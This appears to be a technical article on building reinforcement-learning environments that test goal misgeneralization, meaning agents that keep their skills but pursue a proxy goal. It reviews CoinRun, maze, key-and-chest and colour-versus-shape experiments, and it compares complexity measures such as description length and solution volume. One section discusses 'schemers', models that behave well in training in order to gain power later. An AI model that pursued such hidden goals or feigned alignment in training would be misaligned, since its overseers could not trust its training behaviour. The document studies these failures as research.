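# Designing goal-misgeneralization environments whose rival goals differ on one measure of complexity

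## Why training can leave an agent's goal undecided

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. Barto and Sutton, in the field's standard textbook, describe it as learning which action to take in each situation to maximize a numerical reward. The learner is not told which actions are correct, and an action may bring a reward only many steps later.

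An agent that earns high reward in training may not pursue its designers' goal in a new situation. If it keeps its skills there but pursues a different goal, the failure is called goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations, including an agent that ran to the end of a game level and ignored the coin it was trained to collect. Many readers take such results as evidence that training favours simple goals, but a goal can be simple in one sense and complex in another.

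### Agents, rewards and levels

The agent is the program that learns. At each step it receives an observation, such as the image on a game screen, and takes an action. The designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number, the reward, to each step. For example, collecting a coin might earn 10 and everything else 0. An episode is one attempt at the task, and its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each possible action in every situation. In current work a neural network computes the policy, and training adjusts the network's parameters, also called weights, so that actions with good consequences become more probable.

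The main experiments on goal misgeneralization use an actor-critic method, which trains two networks together. The actor chooses the actions. The critic estimates how much future reward to expect from the present situation, and training compares each action with that estimate:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the expected return from situation s, Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in s, and the advantage A is Q(s, a) − V(s). A positive advantage makes the action more probable in future. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, warns that the critic is a learned measuring instrument, not a second agent, and that its errors can push the actor in the wrong direction. The actor and critic may be separate networks or share most of their layers. Even with shared layers they can generalize differently, as Langosco and colleagues found in their coin game, so the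 critic's estimates do not reliably show which goal the actor pursues.

A level is one arrangement of the environment's walls and objects and the agent's starting place. In procedural generation, a program produces the levels, in practically unlimited number. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) built sixteen games this way in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that in each game a single random number fixes a level's layout, look and starting positions.

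Variety in the training levels matters because an agent that sees few levels can memorize routes. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found that in some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 to perform as well on new levels as on the training levels. When they instead used one fixed sequence of levels, the agents seemed to make progress, but testing them on levels in a shuffled order showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

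A seed is the random number that fixes a training run's initial weights and levels, so each seed gives one trained agent.

### Skill without the intended goal

The intended goal is the goal that the designer's reward function expresses. A proxy goal is an unintended goal whose pursuit also earned high reward in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress that an agent can learn a proxy goal even when the reward function contains no mistake. One of their cases also separates a wrong goal from a loss of skill. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and in training an expert bot visited them in the correct order, so following the bot earned high reward. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a loss of skill. When they instead used a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong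 order, the agent avoided obstacles as well as before but followed the bot and collected repeated penalties.

Langosco and colleagues turned the distinction into a formula. They compare how probable an agent's path is if the agent pursues a goal, averaged over many possible goals, with how probable it is if the agent follows a fixed rule without a goal, averaged over many such rules. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new situation is low and its path is more probable under the first assumption than the second. They tested this on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a path that led straight to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that wandered at random until it hit a memorized route.

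*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the formula does not formally define "low reward", and Langosco and colleagues concede that the computation becomes intractable in large environments. Shah and colleagues add the useful condition that the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to perform the task. Their definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally or to desire it, and "goal" in this literature primarily describes behaviour.

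According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization can occur only under two conditions. Training must be varied enough to produce skills that work in new environments, and some proxy goal must correlate with the intended goal during training but differ from it afterwards. Neither condition determines which goal the agent will adopt.

### Two goals in a four-cell maze

A hypothetical maze that can be worked out by hand shows why training can leave an agent's goal undecided. The maze is a row of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. The agent starts in one cell and a piece of cheese lies in another. The agent can move left or right, and moving into an end wall leaves it in place. Entering the cheese's cell earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode; otherwise the episode ends after ten moves. Each move of delay multiplies the reward by 0.9.

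In training, the cheese is always in cell 4 and the agent starts in one of the other three cells, which gives three levels. On these levels, the goals "reach the cheese" and "reach the right-hand end" both require moving right at every step, so they earn the same reward at the same moment. Goals that earn the same reward on the training levels, as these two do, are rival goals, and the reward does not distinguish them. Moving the cheese gives nine more levels.

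| Position of the cheese | Levels | Cheese goal: moves | Right-end goal: moves | Mean return, cheese goal | Mean return, right-end goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 4 (training) | 3 | right | right | 0.903 | 0.903 |
| Cell 2 or 3, to the right of the start | 3 | right | right | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| To the left of the start | 6 | left | right | 0.935 | 0 |

Only the last six are distinguishing levels, on which rival goals require different behaviour. In the middle row, an agent heading for the right-hand end runs into the cheese by accident. Moving the rewarded object therefore provides a test only if the two goals require different behaviour at the new position.

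Shah and colleagues point out that two settings of a network's weights can both do well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Which one training produces depends on the learner's inductive biases and on chance, such as the random initial weights. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, describes an inductive bias as roughly whatever, apart from the data, makes a learning process more likely to reach one solution than another.

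One can calculate this bias in the four-cell maze. Suppose the actor has no hidden layers. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and favours moving right if the total is positive and left if it is negative. The weights and the constant start at zero. On the training levels, moving right always has the higher expected return, so the average update raises the total. It raises the constant by some amount and each weight by that amount times that weight's input. So what the agent learns depends on how the designer encodes the maze.

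- **Cell coding.** Eight inputs mark the agent's cell and the cheese's cell, with a 1 for the occupied cell and a 0 for the others. The inputs for cheese in cells 1, 2 and 3 are 0 throughout training, so their weights never move. The constant ends up positive, no weight is negative, and the agent goes right on all six distinguishing levels. It has adopted the right-end goal.
- **Difference coding.** A single input gives the cheese's cell number minus the agent's, which is 1, 2 or 3 in training. The weight grows faster than the constant, because the input is never below 1 and often above it. On a distinguishing level the input is −1 or lower, the total is negative, and the agent goes left. It has adopted the cheese goal.

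Both agents train on the same levels with the same rewards and update rule, and both learn to move right on every training level. With random initial weights, the cell coding leaves even more of the agent's goal undecided, because the weights for cheese in cells 1 to 3 keep their initial values, which depend on the seed.

Training can leave the goal undecided even when it includes a few distinguishing levels, where the rival goals call for different behaviour. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved that if the share of such levels is no larger than the shortfall in return that training tolerates, some policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere still counts as good enough. In their maze with cheese in the corner, ordinary training led to goal misgeneralization until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing.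 When the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough to prevent it. A study of inductive bias is cleanest with no distinguishing levels, because the reward then doesn't influence which of the rival goals the agent learns.

An agent's choices can be predictable even where training left its behaviour open. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied 108 agents that had learned, in one or two stages, to fetch an object of a given colour and shape. They put pairs of objects into new mazes and fitted a score to each object for each agent. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used in the fitting. Shape usually guided the choice more than colour did, but when Langosco and colleagues' agent had to choose between the two, it followed colour in 89% of cases.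 The biases are therefore regular enough to study, but they evidently vary with the set-up, and neither result shows that the favoured feature was the simpler one.

### Simple in which sense?

Much of the interest in these small experiments comes from an argument about far more capable systems. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later for its own goals. A great many goals would give a model reason to scheme, so training could produce a schemer with a very simple goal. Some therefore argue that if training favours simple goals, it may favour schemers. Carlsmith takes scheming seriously but gives this argument little independent weight. Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, noted in December 2025 that several different hypotheses about the motives of advanced AI all predict behaviour that training rewards. The same is true of the two goals in the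 maze, though much more is at stake in which motives an advanced AI has.

Carlsmith also complains that discussions of simplicity are often "problematically vague" about what it is. One common measure is the length of the program needed to write down the model's algorithm, which depends on the programming language. There are other measures, and the four-cell maze shows why having several is a problem, because "always move right" is simpler than "move towards the cheese" in four ways. It is shorter to write down. It needs only the constant, whereas the cheese goal needs several weights under the cell coding. Its output never changes with the input. More settings of the weights also produce it. If one leaves out the constant and draws the eight weights of the cell coding at random from one distribution symmetric about zero, about 1 setting in 56 moves right on all twelve levels, and about 1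 in 750 heads for the cheese on all twelve. If a hundred seeds all gave agents with the right-end goal, the result would match the prediction from each of the four measures, so it would support none of them over the others.

Under the difference coding, the measures of complexity no longer agree. "Always move right" is still the shorter rule, and its output is still constant. But if we draw the weight and the constant from the same normal distribution, 25% of the settings now make the agent head for the cheese on every level, and only about 10% make it always move right. The trained agent also learns the cheese goal. The number of suitable weight settings, rather than the length of the rule, could explain this result. Ease of extraction would explain it equally well, because the new coding gives the network the direction of the cheese directly, while before the network had to work it out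 from two positions.

To separate such explanations, an experiment needs rival goals that differ on one complexity measure and match on the others. A complexity measure is a rule that assigns a number to a goal, policy or network based on how complex it is. The two goals should also be equally visible in the input and yield reward equally often. If agents trained from many seeds then tend towards the goal that is simpler on that one measure, the factors the designer matched cannot explain the tendency.

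## What the existing environments vary at the same time

Researchers did not build the existing environments to compare measures of complexity. Langosco and colleagues wanted to show that goal misgeneralization happens at all, and one plausible proxy goal per game was enough for that. They expected proxy goals to be easier to learn than intended ones, for two possible reasons. A proxy goal may depend on features that are simpler, or that the network's inductive biases favour for some other reason. It may also be denser, meaning the agent makes progress on it more often. Later writers sometimes mention only simplicity. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, write that an AI "selects the simplest goal compatible with the data". The games do not support such a specific claim, because in each one the learned goal differed from the intended goal in more than one way.

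Langosco and colleagues' agents all played modified games from Procgen, a collection by Cobbe and colleagues. The network received one 64 by 64 pixel image of the game at a time and had no memory. Training normally ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels and took about 30 hours on a GPU, so training with many seeds required a lot of GPU time.

### Coin or end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 and is the only source of reward. During training the coin is always at the right end, next to a wall, but in the test it is in a random place that the agent can reach. The trained agents generally ignored the coin in the test and ran to the end of the level.

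An agent that runs to the end of a level will pick up some coins by accident, so the number it collects means little without a baseline. Armstrong and colleagues tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude policy that ignored the image and kept moving right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.50%. They attribute the gap of 3.63 percentage points to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. They also show a level on which the agent jumps against the end wall forever while the coin is in view behind it. But the crude policy differs from the agent in skill as well as in goal, so the gap could still partly reflect a weak tendency to seek the coin.

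Shah and colleagues ran a better control, training agents from ten seeds with a different algorithm and a network with memory, and testing each on 1,000 episodes. When they made the coin invisible, the agents' reward stayed almost the same, so the agents had probably been collecting coins by accident. Because these networks had memory, the failure can't be due simply to the original agents forgetting a coin they had passed. But in Langosco and colleagues' own control, the agents missed the coin less often than a policy that treats it as invisible would, so the coin may have had a small effect in their version.

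The same figures imply that fewer than half of the levels can separate the rival goals, because a policy that ignores the coin still collects more than half of the coins. A score of 100% is also not a realistic ceiling. An agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained to go for the coin, using their company's proprietary method, collected 71.70%.

The coin may have had so little effect because the agents never learned to perceive it. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2024), CoinRun agents could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. When the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after making a mistake. Further investigation suggests that this internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, CoinRun is a poor test of which goal training tends to produce, because a network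 must represent the coin to learn a goal about it.

The coin goal is easy enough to teach, however. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the smallest share they tried, and goal misgeneralization became much rarer. With 100,000 levels, that is about 2,000 informative ones. Shah and colleagues got the same improvement by spreading the coin over the last fifth of the level, after which their agents also found coins elsewhere. The positions came in steps of 10%, so the coin lay at 80%, 90% or 100% of the level's length and was not at the end in about two thirds of the training levels, although they describe this as mild variety. Both results show that the network can learn the coin goal, but they don't explain why it learned the other goal when the reward was consistent with both.

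Langosco and colleagues also compared the critic's estimates of future reward for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor that followed the critic would have stopped there or turned back. But all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

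They conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases. Their different tasks may also matter. The actor needs only a direction, which hardly changes across the training levels. The critic's estimate depends on how far away the coin is and how many obstacles remain, so it needs some sign that the end is near. "Reach the end of the level" also covers at least two goals, moving right and reaching the wall, which the training reward did not separate either.

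The differences between the coin goal and the goal of moving right are considerable:

- "Move right" is shorter to write down, since it mentions no object.
- It calls for nearly the same action at every step, apart from jumps.
- It does not require the agent to detect the coin. The end wall is also a much larger object than the coin.
- The agent can make progress on it from the first step. The game's view scrolls with the agent, so in training the coin appears on the screen only near the end.

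On the test levels, the coin is usually nearer than the end, and this shorter path is the only difference that favours the coin. The agents' behaviour therefore shows that some combination of the other differences outweighed the shorter path, but it does not show which ones.

### Cheese or corner

In the game from Langosco and colleagues' first maze experiment, here called Maze I, the agent is a mouse rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese is always in the upper right corner. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. Walls force the mouse to turn, so it must navigate rather than repeat one action. This makes Maze I a better test than CoinRun, where a policy close to "press right" already does well.

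The researchers then widened the region where the cheese could be during training, from a single cell to size 16. Training with wider regions improved performance on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner no longer predicted the reward perfectly.

Geometry may explain part of this. If the cheese lies within a few cells of the corner, an agent that heads for the corner has to look for the cheese only at the end of its route. In CoinRun, a randomly placed coin could lie anywhere along the level. The 2% share of random coins and the width of the cheese region are therefore not comparable measures of how strongly the agent favors its proxy goal.

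*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines one of these agents, which was trained with the cheese always in the top right 5-by-5 region. In some mazes it ignored the cheese and went to the corner, and in others it went to the cheese. An agent can evidently combine the two goals, so an experiment that scores each agent as having only one, such as "the corner goal", would lose information.

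Abdel Sadek and colleagues have since varied the region in their 13-by-13 mazes. They left the cheese in the very corner on most training levels and moved it within a larger or smaller region on the rest. Ordinary training gave poor results at every region size. Moving an object can also change more than the goal. In these mazes, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 18% of levels with the cheese in the corner, but in about 7% of levels with it elsewhere. A designer who compares success rates across such levels has to remove the impossible ones first.

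The rival goals in Maze I are reaching the top right corner and reaching the cheese. The corner goal does not require the agent to detect the cheese, which is only two or three pixels wide in the largest mazes and much harder to see than the maze's edges. Most moves on the way to the corner are also up or to the right, though the direction is far from constant. On the test levels, the cheese is usually nearer than the corner, as the coin was usually nearer in CoinRun. Which goal has the shorter description is less clear than in CoinRun. "Go to the top right cell" and "go to the cell with the cheese" are about equally long in English. In a programming language, the first might need the maze's dimensions and the second a search for an object, and either could be shorter depending on which commands the language provides.

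### Keys or chests

In the Keys and Chests maze, the agent picks up a key by walking over it. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, it opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, and in the test there were twice as many keys as chests.

With k keys and c chests, an agent can open at most min(k, c) chests. If training has 4 keys and 8 chests, for example, every key can open a chest, so collecting all the keys is the right strategy. If the test has 8 keys and 4 chests, the last four keys are useless. Langosco and colleagues' agent nevertheless went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top right of the screen and spent the rest of the episode there.

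"Collect keys" is not strictly a rival goal, because an agent that only collected keys would get no reward. The agent learned to collect as many keys as possible and occasionally visit chests, which earned a high reward where chests were plentiful. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it may have learned this because collecting keys is less sparse than opening chests, an explanation based on frequency rather than simplicity. The learned goal is also shorter to state, because it leaves out the intended goal's requirement to stop collecting once the agent has enough keys, and it doesn't require comparing two numbers.

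Another difference is that the test levels hold twice as many keys as chests, so an agent that merely walked to the nearest object would mostly collect keys. Each step of delay in these experiments also multiplied the reward by 0.999, so a 50-step detour lowers the value of a chest by only about 5%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a newer version with 3 keys and 10 chests in training and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test. Ordinary training still failed in that version until about 10% of the training levels had many keys, but the numbers of keys and chests are still unequal.

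Shah and colleagues devised a related game, Monster Gridworld, in which the difference between the goals is easier to state. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. A shield earns nothing but destroys one monster. The intended behaviour is to collect shields while there are monsters, and apples once the monsters are gone. The proxy goal is to collect shields whether or not there are monsters, which is shorter because it drops the condition.

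Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, were tested on 200-step episodes. They collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes, though they did not pursue shields exclusively. Agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost like those trained on 200-step episodes. The 25-step agents had hardly ever been without monsters during training, so they had little opportunity to learn the condition, whatever its length. Their behavior therefore may not reflect a preference for the shorter rule.

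### Colour or shape

In the second maze experiment, Maze II, the goals no longer differ in position. During training, the agent is rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line placed at random. The test maze contains a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent must choose by colour or by shape. Excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem, Langosco and colleagues' agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102). Chance could shift that figure by about six percentage points either way. These trials measure how consistently an agent behaves, and finding out how often training produces such agents would require many training runs with different seeds.

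Colour may seem the simpler feature because a single pixel shows it, whereas a shape takes several pixels in a certain arrangement. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated the cause of the result by training over 1,000 agents and testing them on more than 10 million episodes.

They first noticed that the line and the gem were often missing from the agent's images. The game draws its picture at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, the thin line disappeared about half of the time and the gem about 20% of the time. Otherwise, one to four coloured pixels remained. If the two objects disappear independently, the agent could see both in only about 40% of the test mazes, and in about half of the mazes it saw no red line to go to. The line also disappeared in training, so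 the agent may have learned some search routine, such as following the left wall, for when it saw no goal. The line and the gem were also slightly different shades of yellow.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler version. They redrew the objects in pure colours and used only 5-by-5 mazes without dead ends, so that the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. A training run took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could run 100 seeds for a single experiment.

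They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels. They measured skill by episode length, which averages 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one that moves at random, and measured preference separately by counting which object the agent reached first. To find out how often an agent touches the other object by accident, they paired a yellow line with an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated a rate of 80% as a full preference.

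The researchers replicated the original result. Most of the 100 agents trained on the yellow line strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the yellow gem, while others still went to the gem. If agents simply went by colour, this should not have happened, because the training line was neither red nor green.

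The explanation is that computers store an image as three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow has no channel of its own and is stored as full red and full green with no blue. An agent can therefore learn to detect the yellow line in either the red or the green channel, and both work equally well in training. On a black background, an agent that used only one channel and otherwise relied on shape would behave as follows.

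| Channel in which the agent detects the line | Choice between yellow gem and red line | Choice between yellow gem and green line |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Gem, because the red line is invisible | Green line, because it looks exactly like the training line |
| Red | Red line, because it looks exactly like the training line | Gem, because the green line is invisible |

The green-channel agent learned to go by neither colour nor shape, but an experimenter who ran only the first test would conclude that it goes by colour, and the second test would suggest that it goes by shape. Neither channel is simpler than the other. Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the choice of channel arbitrary, and in their experiments it varied with the seed.

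On the original textured backgrounds, the results do not fully fit this scheme. Nearly all the agents with a clear preference chose the gem over the red line, which suggests they relied on the green channel, but many also chose the gem over the green line, which suggests they relied on the red one. The researchers suspect that the textures caused this, because their colours are unevenly spread over the three channels. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for the red and green lines became much more alike. Given a choice between a red and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

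If the channel explains the apparent preference for colour, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. They did, but the preference for green lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in the preference for the yellow gem. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned both the shape and a colour.

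Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents on a red line against black, where only the red channel carries any information, and expected no misgeneralization. When these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they again split about evenly. The researchers do not know why. The green in the yellow line was new to these networks and may have disturbed some of them, but nobody has tested this.

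They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels, varying only the seed. Only one agent was highly capable and still strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random movement when the lines appeared in a single channel. An experiment with five or ten seeds would almost certainly miss such agents, and if it happened to include one, researchers might mistake its behavior for typical.

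The study concedes that 5-by-5 mazes may be too uniform for an agent to learn anything general, and that more complex agents might really prefer colour or shape. In Brown and Young's newer mazes, for example, shape usually mattered more than colour. But the 89% in Maze II is no longer good evidence of a preference for simple features, because the two objects differed in visibility and the image encoding alone could produce the preference.

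### The differences side by side

Image encoding matters in newer environments too. Cheese on a Dish, by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, is a maze with a dish that usually holds the cheese. The agent receives a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of thing is. Apart from this encoding, the two goals are symmetric, because neither object is nearer or rewarded more often, and the rules for finding them are equally long.

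In their main experiments, six grids showed the dish's position and one showed the cheese's. When they reduced the six to one, ordinary training still worked fairly well even with few distinguishing levels. Extra copies made the agents significantly more likely to pursue the dish. This comparison is the closest that published work on goal misgeneralization has come to varying one thing at a time, but it varies availability, which is how easily a network can extract a cue from its input, rather than the complexity of either goal.

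Each entry in the following table shows which goal a difference favours. The entries are judgements based on the design of the games, not published measurements. CoinRun is the least informative of the five environments, because five of its six differences favour the goal that the agents learned. The goals in Maze II look well matched on most rows, but the remaining differences still undermined its result.

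| Difference | CoinRun: coin or level end | Maze I: cheese or corner | Maze II: red line or yellow gem | Keys and Chests: chests or keys | Cheese on a Dish: cheese or dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter description | Level end | Depends on the language | Even | Keys | Even |
| More pixels or input grids | Level end | Corner | Gem | Keys, which also appear in the inventory | Dish |
| More frequent reward or progress | Level end | Even | Even | Keys | Even |
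| Nearly constant action | Level end | Corner, in part | Even | Even | Even |
| Shorter path on test levels | Coin | Cheese, usually | Even on average | Keys, which are more numerous | Even on average |
| Less to perceive | Level end | Corner | Gem, if one pixel is enough to show colour | Keys, since the agent need not compare numbers | Even, apart from the extra grids |

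## Complexity measures that can be computed for a goal

Informal judgements, such as that one goal has a "shorter description", are enough to show that a game's rival goals differ in several ways at once. To build two goals that differ on one measure and match on the others, a designer needs numbers. The designer must also decide whether to measure the goal or the behaviour that achieves it, because a simple goal can require complex behaviour.

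### Goal, policy, value function or network

The following table distinguishes four objects for each of the two rival goals in the four-cell maze. Here, a is the number of the agent's cell and c is the number of the cheese's cell. The value function is what a perfect critic would learn if the agent were rewarded for reaching the given goal.

| Object | Cheese goal | Right-end goal |
|---|---|---|
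| Goal, a rule that marks some states as success | a = c | a = 4 |
| Policy, a rule that picks an action in each state | right if c > a, otherwise left | always right |
| Value function, the expected return from each state | 0.9 to the power (distance to the cheese − 1) | 0.9 to the power (distance to cell 4 − 1) |
| Trained network | any weights that produce the policy | any weights that produce the policy |

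The two goals are about equally complex, since each compares the agent's cell with one other number. Their policies differ in complexity because the policy for the right-end goal takes the same action for every input. The value function for that goal still takes three values (1, 0.9 and 0.81), so the critic has more to learn than the actor, as in CoinRun.

Adding walls can make the policy for a goal much more complex while the goal itself, a = c, stays the same. In an empty room of 11 by 11 cells, an agent can reach the cheese just by comparing its row and column with the cheese's. In a maze of the same size, it has to find a route, and the right first move may lead away from the cheese. A search algorithm might have to visit most of the maze's cells before it could choose that move.

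On the training levels of the four-cell maze, the policies for both rival goals always move right, so a measure computed only on those levels gives both policies the same complexity. The designer has to include distinguishing levels, where the two policies act differently, and the result may depend on which ones are included. A reasonable choice is to measure the policy's complexity over every level the environment can generate, and to report the complexity of the goal rule and of the value function separately.

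### Carlsmith's two senses and some sample numbers

Carlsmith distinguishes two senses in which a model can be simple. "Re-writing simplicity", which he takes from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, measures the length of the program needed to rewrite the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. "Parameter simplicity" measures how many parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith often prefers parameter simplicity because it doesn't require a choice of programming language and because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate. An algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more for other work, which could raise the reward. He finds this the most convincing reason to expect training to favour simplicity.

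Description length measures re-writing simplicity, and minimal network size most closely matches parameter simplicity. The other measures do not exactly match either sense of simplicity. The rest of this section derives the following values for the two policies in the four-cell maze.

| Measure | What it counts | Always move right | Move towards the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | Bits in the shortest program, in a language of eight commands | 3 | 18 |
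| Minimal network size, cell coding | Parameters in the smallest network without hidden layers | 1 | 5 |
| Minimal network size, difference coding | The same | 1 | 1 |
| Average sensitivity, positions in binary | Input bits whose flipping changes the action, on average | 0 | 1.5 |
| Fourier degree, positions in binary | Most input bits that one term of the rule's formula combines | 0 | 4 |
| Solution volume, cell coding without a constant | Share of random weight settings that implement the policy | 1 in 56 | 1 in 750 |
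| Solution volume, difference coding | The same | 10% | 25% |
| Computation steps | Comparisons per move | 0 | 1 |

"Always move right" is the simpler policy in most rows, but the difference coding removes its advantage in both minimal network size and solution volume.

### Description length

The description length of a rule r in a given language is the length of the shortest program that computes it:

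DL(r) = min { length(p) : program p computes r }

Suppose the language has eight commands: AGENT, CHEESE, END, EQUAL, GREATER, IF, LEFT and RIGHT. Each command then takes 3 bits. The cheese goal is "EQUAL AGENT CHEESE" and the right-end goal is "EQUAL AGENT END", so each goal takes 9 bits. The policy for the right-end goal is "RIGHT", which takes 3 bits. The policy for the cheese goal is "IF GREATER CHEESE AGENT RIGHT LEFT", which takes 18 bits. So even within one language, the goals have the same length but their policies differ by 15 bits.

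The choice of commands matters as much. If the designer replaces END with TOWARDS, the cheese policy becomes "TOWARDS CHEESE", and the difference shrinks to 3 bits. Switching between general-purpose languages changes a description length by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other, so theorists often ignore such differences. Carlsmith is unsure when that constant matters. It clearly matters for goals in small environments, because a translation program would be far longer than 15 bits.

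Kolmogorov complexity is the length of a rule's shortest program in a general-purpose language, and no algorithm can compute it for every rule. Some short programs run for a very long time, and no general method can determine whether they will ever stop and produce the right output. The eight-command language avoids this problem because it has no loops. A designer could check all 37,448 strings of one to five commands to confirm that no program shorter than 18 bits produces the cheese policy.

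The commands also contain assumptions about what the agent already perceives. CHEESE takes only 3 bits because the language already locates the cheese. An agent that receives a 64 by 64 image has to learn to detect the cheese, and a program that started from the pixels would be much longer. Carlsmith makes a similar point about advanced models, where the relevant measure is the extra complexity of pursuing something the model already has a concept of.

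Description length can also take account of how well a rule fits the training data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) adds the length of the rule's description to the length of the data's description given the rule. A complex rule that predicts better gives a shorter total only once there is enough data. The theory therefore implies that learners start with simple shortcuts and move to more complex features as the data grows, and networks trained on a partly synthetic benchmark followed that order. Rival goals fit the training data equally well, so their totals differ only in the length of the rule's description.

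A designer can calculate the description length of each rival goal before training, but cannot easily calculate it for whatever the agent learned. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026), which proposes a different measure, notes that description lengths are difficult to quantify for the functions that networks compute.

### Minimal network size

The minimal network size of a rule is the number of parameters in the smallest network of a given family that learns it. For tiny networks, one can work it out by hand. In the four-cell maze, if the network has no hidden layers and the designer can leave out any weight, "always move right" needs one parameter, a positive constant. Under the difference coding, where the input is c − a, "move towards the cheese" also needs one parameter, a positive weight. Under the cell coding, it needs five: a constant of 1,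 weights of −2 for the agent in cell 3, the agent in cell 4 and the cheese in cell 1, and a weight of 2 for the cheese in cell 4. No choice of four parameters gives the right action on all twelve levels.

For larger networks, the usual method is to train networks of increasing size until one learns the rule. The size of that network is only an upper limit on the size needed to represent the rule, because a smaller network may have weights that represent it but that training failed to find. The limit also applies only to the network family and input coding used.

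Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, the study closest to the experiment proposed here, although they trained image classifiers, which receive no rewards and take no actions. Their pictures showed simple shapes on a black background, with varying colour, scale, shape and orientation. In the training pictures, these four cues always varied together. For example, all the pictures of the first class might show small red squares at one angle. Any one cue was therefore enough to classify every training picture correctly, so the cues were equal in predictivity, which is how reliably a cue indicates the right answer in training.

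The test pictures combined the cues in new ways. For each cue, the researchers measured how often the network's answer agreed with it. With three classes, a network that relies entirely on colour scores 100% for colour and 33.3% for each other cue. They trained three architectures: a fully connected network with five hidden layers, a 20-layer convolutional network (ResNet20), and a vision transformer, which divides the picture into patches. They repeated the experiments with 10 random initializations.

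All three architectures relied mainly on colour, with scores near 100%. In the fully connected network and the transformer, the other cues stayed at the chance level of 33.3%. Only ResNet20 showed an order among them, with scale first, then shape, then orientation. With colour left out, scale became the dominant cue. On photographs of faces, with two classes, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. But these three cues together did not explain the networks' accuracy, so the networks probably also used an unlabelled cue.

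To explain the order, the researchers trained versions of ResNet20 with different numbers of channels. For each cue they looked for the smallest version that could learn to classify by that cue with a training error below 1%.

| Cue | Preference in ResNet20 | Smallest sufficient network | Rank by size of basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 1.2K parameters | 1 |
| Scale | 2 | 4.6K parameters | 3 |
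| Shape | 3 | 17.6K parameters | 2 |
| Orientation | 4 | more than 273K parameters | 4 |

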